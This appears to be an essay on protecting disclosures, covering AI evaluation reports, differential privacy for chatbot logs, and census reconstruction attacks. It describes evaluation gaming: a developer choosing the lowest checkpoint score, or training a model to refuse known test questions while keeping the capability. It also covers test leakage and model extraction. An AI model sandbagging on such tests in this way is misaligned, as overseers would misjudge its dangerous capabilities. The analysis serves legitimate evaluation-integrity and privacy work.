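AI developers can coarsen evaluation results by giving a range of scores, or by saying only whether the model crossed a threshold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend reporting on thresholds as a minimum. They cite Meta's public account of its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 as an example of too little detail. It was one sentence, saying that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities".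 Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards, and that information would have helped an intruder very little.

A verdict about a threshold also means little unless readers know where the threshold is. Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on chemistry questions related to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Both OpenAI models would exceed a threshold of 60%, but none of the four would exceed 80%. The verdict leaves out the models' safeguards too. GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%.

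Saying that a model "exceeds expert performance" is a kind of top-coding, because the phrase covers both a model slightly better than experts and one far better. This is a bigger problem here than in a survey. Many users of income data can manage without the exact incomes of the very rich, but governments particularly need to know about extreme capabilities.

A developer can publish one harmless question instead of a random sample of questions. This shows readers the format and perhaps the difficulty. They can't estimate anything from it, because the developer picked it for being harmless, and harmless questions may be easier than the rest. The developer could also invent a question with the same structure about a harmless organism, much as an agency makes synthetic records, but readers would have to trust that it resembles the real questions.

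A fuller alternative is to publish proxy questions, which test knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough to release. WMDP-Chem, the chemistry test that Bowen and colleagues used, has about 400 of them. These questions may be only narrowly safe to publish. When Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests, an automated filter classed 39 of the results as unsafe.

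### Why noise doesn't suit a single finding

Noise added to survey records largely cancels out when a user averages many of them, but it still obscures one person's value from an intruder. With a finding about a model, legitimate readers and intruders rely on the same number, so noise misleads both equally.

The intruder also has less need for an exact score, so blurring it doesn't hide the capability. Someone who wants help with a weapon will probably find a model that scores 55% about as interesting as one that scores 65%, and can learn more by trying it.

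A government may need an accurate score because a decision can depend on it. Suppose a model scores 68%, the threshold for extra safeguards is 70%, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The published score will be above the threshold about one time in three. Swapping two models' scores would be no better, since both reports would be wrong. A developer with a product to sell could also blame the noise for an error in its favor, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

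Test scores are already uncertain enough without added noise. If the questions are a random sample of those the tester could have asked, a score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 100 questions, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 points would widen the interval to about 46% to 74%.

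A developer that reports a range of 50–70% is therefore making a true statement about as precise as the test allows. Readers lose little information, particularly if they also know the number of questions, but the same is true of an intruder. If it is too dangerous to reveal that the capability exists, the developer has to suppress the finding, because rounding it won't help.

### Statistics on how people use a chatbot

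One kind of information AI companies hold, the record of what people type to their chatbots, resembles a census. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

In a sample of 250,000 conversations, those shares would amount to about 14,400 about politics and 5 that broke the rules. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change any result. A fairly strict limit (ε = 0.1) might add noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each count. That noise would typically move the share for politics by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would swamp the count of 5.

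Anthropic's analysis tool doesn't offer a formal guarantee of this kind. It uses AI models to remove personal details, and it drops small groups of conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company used the tool to run studies for three outside research groups. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz used a local copy of the tool and found that systems without formal guarantees can leak details of a user's conversation.

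Google researchers have built a system that does have a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, and another turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm with added noise chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
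3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words.
4. A model writes a description of each cluster from the keywords alone.

The model that writes the descriptions has no access to the conversations, so it cannot repeat private details from them, even if it follows its instructions badly. The cap of five keywords limits how much one conversation can change the counts, and therefore how much noise the system needs.

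Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the topics found by a similar system without formal privacy as the correct answer and measured how many of them Urania also found. The ε in this table is the total for all steps, including building the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | 0.91 |
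| Very low | 17 | 0.72 |
| Low | 14 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.27 |
| High | 5 | 0.08 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one. Even the high setting gives weak privacy protection compared with the school-funding example, where ε was 2.52 or 0.1. With an ε of 5, including one conversation can make a result about 148 times as likely, apart from a small extra allowance.

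An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons, although both got very low marks when the judge scored them separately. The main loss was in coverage. Between the very low and low settings, the number of descriptions fell by 11% and the share of topics found by 36%, so the clustering may be systematically excluding some kinds of conversation, though Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which. If rare topics are lost first, as seems likely, the method is weakest at finding misuse, one of the things a developer would most like to count.

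Some of the same researchers have since built a replacement, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026). They blame the noisy clustering and do without it. An AI model proposes topics from noisy keyword counts, then sorts the conversations into them. More noise makes the topics broader rather than jumbled, and the topic descriptions fit the conversations better than Urania's. Processing a dataset of about a million short texts cost about $175, against $40 for Urania. But if the noise leaves no usable keywords, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, which could look sensible but have little to do with the data.

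Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who discusses an illness in fifty conversations has much less protection. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) provides a guarantee for each person by capping their total contribution before adding noise. The system needs a list of topics fixed in advance, so it can measure only known concerns. Razeghi tested this per-person protection on product and restaurant reviews, not on chatbot conversations.

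Google has used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini chatbot, and sorted them into roughly 800 clusters. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result only about 4% more likely.

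Sampling probably helps to explain why privacy could be so much stricter than in the earlier tests. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the analysis, and nobody knows which ones did, an ε for the analysis becomes ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for the whole procedure. With a q of 1%, an ε of 1.6 falls to about 0.04. A company with a vast number of conversations can leave most of them out and still have enough to analyze.

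The broad results look usable, but the finer ones are doubtful. One broad result is that nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images involved pictures of people. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that noise rules out precise comparisons of how wordy different kinds of request are. Yet they rank countries by how often users specify the position of objects in an image, with Germany at 28.2% and the United States at 28.1%. They included any country with more than 100 such conversations. For a country near that cut-off, the sampling error alone is over 2 percentage points, so its place in the ranking means little.

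Differential privacy also protects only the people who had the conversations. If thousands of users shared a trick for getting a chatbot to help with weapons, their conversations could form a cluster so large that the noise would barely affect it, and the published description might point other people towards the trick. The developer would have to notice and suppress that description.

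## Adding up what separate releases reveal together

Agencies and AI developers publish continually, and an intruder can combine figures from different tables, years and publishers. A new release that passes every check on its own can still let an intruder work out what an older release withheld.

### Four firms and five totals

In the post *An American privacy emergency* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork uses a hypothetical county to show that coarsening can fail to protect firms. The county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Dwork co-invented differential privacy, and she and six other researchers signed the post to protest the 2026 ban on noise.

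The agency in the example won't publish any single firm's number of employees, so each total it publishes covers two firms. With invented staff numbers, the totals might look like this:

| Total | Firms it covers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both firms in North Bend | 52 |
| B | Both firms in South Bend | 43 |
| C | Both breweries | 65 |
| D | Both bottling companies | 30 |
| E | The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company) | 58 |

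The first four totals allow many possible employee counts. D adds no information, because it always equals A + B − C. If North Bend's brewery has x employees, then North Bend's bottling company has 52 − x, South Bend's brewery has 65 − x, and South Bend's bottling company has x − 22. None of these can be negative, so x could be anything from 22 to 52.

Total E gives x + (x − 22) = 58, so x is 40, and the other three firms have 12, 25 and 18 employees. An official who checked E alone would see a total for two firms, like the others. E might even come from a different office that studies company ownership and has never looked at the beer tables.

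Each of these totals covers only two firms, so a minimum count of three would have blocked all five. The example shows that totals that look harmless can together reveal confidential information, though a careful agency might not publish them.

### A census block of seven people

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) gives an example that does respect a minimum of three. Garfinkel and Abowd worked at the Census Bureau, which was then preparing to add noise to the 2020 census, and Abowd later signed Dwork's post. Both examples therefore come from the same side of the argument over noise, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

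A fictional agency publishes these figures about a fictional block:

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

It withholds the figures for Black males, white males, white females and single adults, among others. A reader can still rebuild every record by hand, because a group's mean age multiplied by its size gives the sum of its members' ages.

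1. The ages of the four Black residents add up to 194, and those of the three who are female add up to 110. The fourth is therefore a Black man aged 84.
2. The ages of the four female residents add up to 134. Subtracting the same 110 leaves one white woman, aged 24.
3. The ages of the three males add up to 132, so the two white ones have ages that add up to 48. The median for males is 30, so they are 30 and 18.
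4. The median for Black females is 36, so one of them is 36 and the ages of the other two add up to 74. The median for all four Black residents is 51, halfway between 36 and the next age up, which must be 66. The youngest is then 8.
5. The ages of the four married adults add up to 216. Only 30, 36, 66 and 84 do that.

Garfinkel and colleagues used general-purpose software for the job, the kind that searches for solutions to logical puzzles. They turned the table into 6,755 true-or-false variables and 252,575 conditions. One program found the answer in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop and another in under a tenth of a second. The same software can handle some puzzles with millions of variables.

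The fictional agency made an obvious mistake by publishing the row for Black females while withholding the one for Black males. Without the row for Black females, two solutions fit the table, and the intruder can't tell which is right. But both include a white woman of 24, another woman of 36 and a married man of 30. Withholding the rows for females and males instead leaves eight solutions, all of which contain the full records of the four Black residents.

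For the 2010 census, the Bureau tabulated six facts about each person and published about 25 statistics per person. Garfinkel and colleagues thought someone could in theory rebuild the whole census from those statistics, though probably not with the programs they had used on the block. The Bureau has tried to do this itself, and statisticians still dispute what its attempt proved.

An agency could try to check every new table against everything it had already published. Computer scientists tried this from the 1970s with databases that answered users' questions one at a time, and the work grew exponentially as answers accumulated. They later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Refusing a dangerous question doesn't always help either, because an intruder can learn something from the refusal.

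### Too many answers that are too accurate

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if an agency answers too many questions too accurately, an intruder can rebuild nearly the whole database, even if every answer contains some error. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument.

A database holds one secret about each of n people, which is either 0 or 1 (for example, whether the person has a certain illness). The intruder already knows everything else about them, and asks how many people of a given description have a secret of 1. If bⱼ is person j's secret, and φⱼ is 1 for people who fit the description and 0 for everyone else, the true answer is

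q = φ₁b₁ + φ₂b₂ + … + φₙbₙ

Each of the agency's answers may be wrong by up to αn, where n is the number of people in the data and α is a small fraction. Dinur and Nissim showed that an intruder who gets an answer for every possible group of people can recover all but at most 4αn of the secrets by finding any set of guesses that fits every answer to within αn.

To see why this works, take 100 people and answers that are wrong by up to 5. Suppose a set of guesses is wrong about 21 people. At least 11 of those errors must be in the same direction, for example a guess of 0 when the truth is 1. One of the questions counts the 1s among exactly those 11 people. The true answer is 11, so the agency's answer is at least 6, while the guesses give 0. The difference is more than 5, so the intruder rejects this set of guesses. Any set the intruder doesn't reject is wrong about at most 20 people.

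Asking about every possible group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is infeasible even for 100 people. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version of the attack, which asks random questions and needs a number only proportional to n. The intruder recovers all but α²n² of the secrets, up to a constant factor. That is most of the secrets when the error αn is well below √n. In a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, so answers that are typically wrong by only 100 would not be safe.

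The result applies only when the questions are varied. For some simple kinds, such as a plain histogram, less noise is enough. Errors larger than √n also don't guarantee privacy. An agency could defeat this attack by answering every question from a random half of its records, but that might expose everybody in that half. Some of the same researchers have used the attack successfully in practice, against Diffix, a commercial system built to protect the privacy of the data behind its answers.

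### A budget for privacy

Dwork, Nissim and two others proposed differential privacy in 2006, partly in response to this result. A randomised method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Either database can play either part, so the limit applies to decreases in probability as well as increases.

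The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which *Fast Private Data Release Algorithms for Sparse Queries* (2011) describes among many others. The agency adds a random number x drawn from the distribution with density

(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b)

where the scale b is 1/ε. The noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is b. One person can change a count by at most 1, which shifts the whole curve sideways by 1. At any given point, the height of the curve then changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε.

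The great advantage of this definition is that it composes, meaning that the epsilons of separate releases add. If one release can make a result up to e^ε₁ times as likely and an independent one up to e^ε₂ times, the two together can make a combination of results at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely.

An agency can therefore treat ε as a budget. If it has a total ε of 1 and publishes one count, that count needs noise of scale 1, and a true count of 12 will usually come out between 10 and 14. If it splits the budget evenly across ten counts about the same people, each gets an ε of 0.1 and needs noise of scale 10. Asking for the same count ten times and averaging the answers is less accurate than using the whole budget on one answer, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 instead of 1.4.

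The rule can overstate the total. Counts of separate groups, such as the residents of different counties, don't use up each other's budgets, because each person is in only one group. More refined rules also give a smaller total for a long series of queries, if the agency accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee will fail.

A computer can enforce the budget. OpenDP, a differential privacy software project, teaches a simple filter that subtracts each query's ε from what remains and refuses any query whose ε is larger than the remainder. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) explains that if every query uses the same ε, the agency can work out in advance how many it will answer by dividing the budget by that ε. Someone must still use judgement to choose the total budget, as the Census Bureau found in 2020.

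*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that several organisations with data on the same people can each add their own noise without coordinating. If one uses an ε of 1 and another an ε of 2, the total privacy loss when an intruder combines their releases is at most an ε of 3. With the exact totals in the beer example, by contrast, an agency would have to look at all five together to see the danger.

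### Scores in separate documents

Readers can work out a withheld score by subtracting figures in separate documents, just as they can within one model report. Suppose a developer's model report gives a score of 60% on a test of 100 questions. Months later, the test's creators publish the same model's score of 55% on 80 of the questions, leaving out the 20 they consider too hazardous to discuss. The model answered 60 questions correctly in all and 44 of the 80, so it must have answered 16 of the 20 hazardous questions correctly, or 80%. To prevent this disclosure, either publisher would have needed to know what the other had published or planned to publish.

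Coarsening only partly solves this. If both publishers round their scores to the nearest 5 percentage points, a reader can work out that the model scored between about 60% and 100% on the hazardous questions. That range is wide, but it still shows that the model did better on the questions its testers were most worried about.

Corrections can also reveal results. Suppose the creators drop one faulty question and announce which one. If the model's score falls from 60% to 59.6%, the model had answered that question correctly, because dropping a wrong answer would have raised the score to 60.6%.

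Rebuilding a model's full list of right and wrong answers would take many more figures. By Dinur and Nissim's result, a 100-question test would require roughly 100 or more scores on varied, overlapping groups of questions, and few model reports contain anything like that. A website that let visitors compute the score for any selection of questions would be much riskier. Rounding scores to whole percentages would hardly help, because it changes the count for all 100 questions by at most half a question, while protection requires errors on the order of √100, or 10 questions. But an intruder would gain little from learning that the model answered question 37 correctly unless another document described the questions.

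Developers who give some readers more detail than others have to consider what those readers could learn by pooling their reports. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) discusses the statistical version of this problem, in which analysts receive answers of different accuracy. In the basic solution it tries to improve on, the agency adds fresh noise for each level of trust and doubles ε each time. If three analysts with ε values of 1, 2 and 4 pool their answers, their total is 7, which is less than twice what the most trusted analyst had alone. An AI developer can do better without any noise if each fuller report contains everything in the less detailed ones, because pooling then reveals no more than the fullest report. If the developer gives different extracts to different evaluators, they may together learn more than it meant any one person to know.

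### How a private test leaks

Even one number can leak information if people can ask for it repeatedly. Suppose a competition uses a secret test of 100 yes-or-no questions and lets contestants submit answers as often as they like. A contestant who changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls will have the whole answer key after about 100 submissions.

Contestants can overfit to a test without meaning to, by keeping whatever raises their score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where organisers rank teams by their scores on hidden data. Organisers often round the scores or limit how often a team can submit, but Blum and Hardt call these poorly understood rules of thumb. Their own method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats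 the old one. They proved that this keeps the leaderboard accurate, and it also worked well on real submissions from the competition website Kaggle.

The Ladder's weakness is that one person can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the cube of the accuracy required, so ten accounts require ten times as many questions, and halving the permitted error requires eight times as many. An AI developer with several teams sending models to the same evaluator is much like a contestant with several accounts.

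This matters even if developers don't submit answers by hand, because they save many versions of a model during training and can test each one. Suppose 20 versions would each get 60% in the long run. If each takes a 100-question test with independent luck, the best will score about 69% on average and the worst about 51%. A developer would like to announce the 69% on most tests, but the 51% on a dangerous-capability test, because the lower score makes the model look safer. A developer who knew the questions could also train the model to refuse them while it remained willing to help with similar tasks.

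Differential privacy is a better fit here than it is for a published finding. In 2015 Dwork and other researchers showed that it can keep a test valid through repeated use if each test item is treated like a person's record. When no single item can affect the announced scores much, developers can't tune a model to those items, and its score stays close to its real ability. A follow-up paper gives a simpler and more general proof, according to its abstract on CPS-VO, an online research archive.

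How much the noise distorts a score depends on the size of the test. Suppose an evaluator allows a total ε of 1 for ten rounds of scoring. Each count of correct answers then needs noise of scale 10. That is a negligible tenth of a percentage point on a test of 10,000 questions, but 10 percentage points on a test of 100, and tests tend to be small when expert biologists must write every question. An evaluator could still give a developer noisy scores during training and save the exact score for the final report. Releasing one exact score would end the formal guarantee, though in practice it would reveal very little about any one question.

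SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, relies on simpler defences:

- It keeps some tasks that it shares with no outside body, called a holdout set, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest.
- It gives developers only overall summary statistics, so that they can't pick out particular tasks and train for them. It doesn't share the solutions to its private tasks.
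- It adds marker strings (also called canary strings) to its tests. These are unusual sequences of characters, and if one turns up in public, the tasks around it have probably leaked.

The comparison with a holdout set is probably the most useful of these, because it can detect a leak whatever caused it. But it needs many tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% on 80 shared tasks and 65% on 20 secret ones. The 15-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 200 secret tasks, the same gap would be about 2.7 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

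Summary statistics protect the tasks in a single report, but a developer who collects many summaries can compare them, as the contestants do. Marker strings can't reveal a leak if someone has deleted them or reworded the questions. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers has to send the questions there, so even a holdout set stays secret only if the developer doesn't read them.

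### Learning about a model from its answers

A developer who lets people use a model without publishing it releases a little information with every answer. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Carlini and others that people can analyse these numbers from multiple answers to work out details of a model's size and architecture that its developer has kept secret.

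Evaluators who work for several AI companies can also accumulate secrets, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Each company may have approved everything it showed them, but no company controls what they can learn by combining it with what the others showed them.

Outsiders can also build a rival model through distillation, which means training it on the accumulated answers of a stronger model. The rival picks up some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone copying the weights.

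This weakens the case for lending a model, because the lender's control over its users doesn't extend to a rival model trained on the lent model's answers. The rival model's developer may also publish that model's weights. The rival is an imperfect copy, and how much of a dangerous capability it gains probably depends on which answers its developer collected.

A cap on each customer's use resembles a privacy-loss budget but lacks the mathematics that makes the budget meaningful, because nobody can calculate how many answers it takes to pass on a particular skill. A cap also applies to each account separately, so a determined company can get around it by opening many accounts.

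### Why misuse hazard has no budget

No composition rule exists for misuse hazard. Under differential privacy, two releases that each have an ε of zero also have a total ε of zero, so an intruder who combines them learns nothing about any individual. But two pieces of information about a weapon can each be useless alone and dangerous together, in which case adding their separate hazards would understate the total. Adding would overstate it when the second piece only repeats the first.

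Differential privacy's guarantee also holds whatever else the intruder knows. But the hazard of a published detail depends heavily on what other information is available, including scientific papers and explanations available from rival models, and that information changes after publication. A hint that is useless when published may become useful months later because someone else has released a better model.

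Statisticians' partial rule for exact figures may be more instructive. *Composition*, a technical discussion of when noiseless counts are safe to combine, identifies dependence between the counts as the main obstacle. In its problem case, knowing the first answer leaves only two possibilities for the second. If an agency can bound that dependence, it can also bound the combined loss of privacy. Nobody can measure the dependence between two passages of a safety report this way, but a reviewer can ask how much someone who had read the earlier passage would gain from the new one.

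To answer it, reviewers need to know what is already out. Developers and evaluators could keep a shared release register, which would record what each of them had disclosed about a model, to whom and when. For the test of 100 questions, it might look like this:

| Month | Who released it | Who received it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Developer | Everyone | The score on all 100 questions |
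| June | The test's creators | Everyone | The score on the 80 less hazardous questions |
| July | An outside evaluator | A conference audience | A remark that the other 20 questions are all about one kind of laboratory task |

Software could have caught the June problem, because finding it takes only subtraction. Catching the July problem would require a person to notice that the remark turns a score of 80% on 20 unnamed questions into a statement about what the model is good at. The register would give an intruder many hints in one place, so its keepers would have to restrict who could read it.

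OpenDP's filter rejects a query when the remaining budget is too small. A register can't do this because it has no total budget to subtract from. A reviewer who wanted to stop the July remark could argue that, after the two earlier entries, a third disclosure about the same questions was too many, but the evaluator could reasonably ask why the limit was two.

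## Attacking one's own release before others do: the 2010 census test and its critics

A publisher that has no budget to count against can still attack a release to find out what it reveals. Before publication, a few people combine the draft with everything already public and try to work out the details the publisher means to withhold. Companies test their computer networks in much the same way, by hiring people to break in.

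The best-documented attack of this kind is the Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 census. The Bureau ran it years after publishing the tables, too late to protect the people in them, but the attack became the main argument for adding noise to the 2020 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They all worked on the attack as Bureau employees or contractors. Critics have disputed nearly every step of the attack.

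### Two sets of rules for the same data

The Bureau held one record for each of 308,745,538 people in 2010. It swapped some households with others elsewhere, and all the published figures came from this swapped file. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) notes that the Bureau was more likely to swap unusual households.

At the time, the Bureau applied much stricter rules to microdata than to tables. The public microdata covered only a tenth of the records, coarsened some answers, and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. The tables had no further protection, because the Bureau assumed that combining people into totals would hide them. Yet many tables covered single census blocks, the smallest census areas. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one resident.

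This difference makes sense only if nobody can reconstruct the records from the tables. But the Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, and reconstruction theory suggests that so many accurate figures will reveal the records.

### Rebuilding the records

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets, which contain about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas. The tables count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity (in the census, whether someone is Hispanic) for each block and each tract, a larger area made up of blocks.

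Some blocks' records can be reconstructed without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. No single table contains his full description, but one shows that he was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

For larger blocks, the team turned the published counts into equations and used commercial software to find records that satisfied them all, much as in the fictional block of seven people. The block tables give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, so the sex and age group of every record are already known. The software only has to work out the race and ethnicity for each one.

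A set of records that fits the published tables may still be wrong. In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) describe the argument that people are protected when many different sets fit, because most of those sets don't match the real data. To test this argument, Abowd and colleagues wrote a second program that calculates the most that two sets of records can differ if both fit the tables. When the maximum difference is zero, only one set fits, and the intruder knows that it is right. An intruder could run this check too, because it uses only published tables.

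In 70% of inhabited blocks, the tables the team used fit only one set of records. These blocks are mostly small, and they hold 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Across the whole country, no other solution could differ from the team's in more than 20.1% of the records. When the team left out two of its 34 sets of tables, the number of people in blocks with only one solution fell from 97 million to 83 million, so an intruder who used more of the 180 sets would presumably recover more people's records with certainty.

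That certainty applies to the swapped file, not to what people wrote on their census forms. The rebuilt records agreed with the original answers for 91.9% of people when age was in groups, but for only 46.6% when it was in single years. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the agreement by age group was 74%. The swapped file agreed with the original answers no better than that, so the errors in those blocks came almost entirely from swapping.

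### Putting names to the records

The rebuilt records have no names, so the team simulated an intruder who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates and wants to learn each person's race and ethnicity. The intruder works out which block an address is in, looks for a rebuilt record there with the same sex and age, and copies its race and ethnicity onto the list. The Bureau then checked the copied race and ethnicity against the person's real answers.

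The team tried two lists. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 37% of its entries matched the census on person, block, sex and age group. The other came from the census answers and so represented an intruder with perfect information.

With the perfect list, the intruder found a matching record for 97% of people and got the race and ethnicity right in 77.9% of those cases. But in many blocks nearly everyone has the same race and ethnicity, so guessing the most common combination in each block would do almost as well. With the commercial list, guessing this way did better than the attack, 45.9% to 41.2%.

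The results look very different for people who are unlike their neighbours. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "white" for everyone is right for 90% of them but wrong for the Asian resident. If that person had not answered the census, the block's tables would give no sign that an Asian person lived there. An intruder who uses the tables to infer this person's race correctly must therefore have learned it from the person's own answers, which is a breach of confidentiality under the leave-one-out test.

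Abowd and colleagues narrowed the test to the 3.4 million people who differ from their block's most common race and ethnicity, share their sex and age group with nobody else in the block, and live where only one set of records fits the tables.

| How the intruder gets race and ethnicity (perfect list) | Right, among all matches | Right, among matches in the group of 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| From the rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
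| By guessing the most common combination in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| By guessing at random, in proportion to the block's mix | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The 95% is the share correct among the 2.42 million people, out of 3.36 million, for whom the intruder found a matching record. The intruder was right about 2.30 million, or 68% of the whole group. The original file contained a match for everyone in the group, so swapping must have hidden the rest. With the commercial list, the intruder was again right about 95% of matches, or 560,000 out of 587,000. Those 560,000 were about 0.2% of the population, but still a lot of people to whom the Bureau had promised confidentiality.

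The team also used people's true answers to pick out this group. A real intruder would have to judge by which rebuilt records looked unusual, so the intruder's success rate could be somewhat different.

When the team protected the 2010 data with the noise-based method designed for 2020 and repeated the attack, the success rate in this group fell to 21.8%, about the same as proportional guessing. Correct answers fell from 2.3 million to 147,000. With swapping instead, the success rate was 97.4% when 5% of homes were swapped and still 77.9% when half were. This comparison is a little unfair to swapping, because the experiment didn't concentrate the swaps in the smallest blocks. The Bureau's real 2010 swapping, which favoured unusual households, left fewer people exposed than the 5% version.

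### How much chance explains

The 2025 results are stated much more carefully than the Bureau's earlier claims. The Census Project's *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data* (2021) reports that Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, told a court that an intruder could reidentify at least 52 million people, or around 179 million with outside data.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never calculated how many matches would occur by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random ages and sexes, then drew new random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity is right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9%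 on all four characteristics. The Bureau had used billions of statistics and industrial software to match 46.48% of its reconstructed records to a real person.

Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation lets one resident match any number of random draws, whereas their own method uses each person only once. The correction is fair, because reusing people makes chance look more successful than it is. But they also concede the main point, that simple guessing does about as well as the attack nationally. The objection therefore holds for the national totals, which the Bureau had presented in court, but it doesn't show that nobody was at risk. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random draws in Ruggles and Van Riper's own simulation matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau had matched just over 20% on all four characteristics.

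*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) makes a similar argument with real data. The Bureau had released a version of the 2010 census protected by its new method. Using that version, Francis guessed that everyone in a block had the block's most common race and ethnicity. This was right 75% of the time for 98% of people, and it required only an address. The Bureau's attack on the old data had reached the same 75% for 85% of people, and it also required their age and sex. Francis argued that either the new method fails to protect people or the Bureau's measure counts harmless inferences as breaches.

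Francis thought the measure was at fault, and this criticism of the national figure also holds. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) also notes that differential privacy doesn't control the overall percentage of records that an intruder gets right. But Francis's guess is necessarily wrong about everyone who differs from the majority. Francis had also asked the Bureau for cases in which reidentification revealed substantially more than the statistics were meant to, and the group of 3.4 million provides them. Francis suspected that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on the new data as on the old, but the 21.8% success rate shows that this was wrong for the people most at risk.

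Jarmin and colleagues defended the Bureau using the leave-one-out baseline. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, correctly objected that the original attack hadn't measured disclosure that way. The Bureau adopted the new method years before it published its best evidence for it.

### Look-ups, unique people and circular proof

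Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, argue that the reconstruction was never a technical feat. Their example is a Manhattan block with 50 women aged 22 to 24. The tables show that 44 of the women were white and that 43 of those were not Hispanic, so one was white and Hispanic. Nobody Asian in the block was Hispanic, so none of the five Asian women were. Two of the 50 women were Hispanic, so the second must be the one remaining woman, whose race was "other". By their count, this kind of arithmetic can reconstruct everyone's records in 88% of inhabited blocks.

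The Bureau had said that advances in technology since 2010 had weakened swapping's protection. If someone could have reconstructed most of the records by hand in 2010, that explanation doesn't hold up, and the 2025 paper doesn't show otherwise. Abowd and colleagues answer instead that a simple attack is more worrying because more people can carry it out. They are right about the danger, but Muralidhar and Ruggles are right that the attack didn't require technology developed after 2010.

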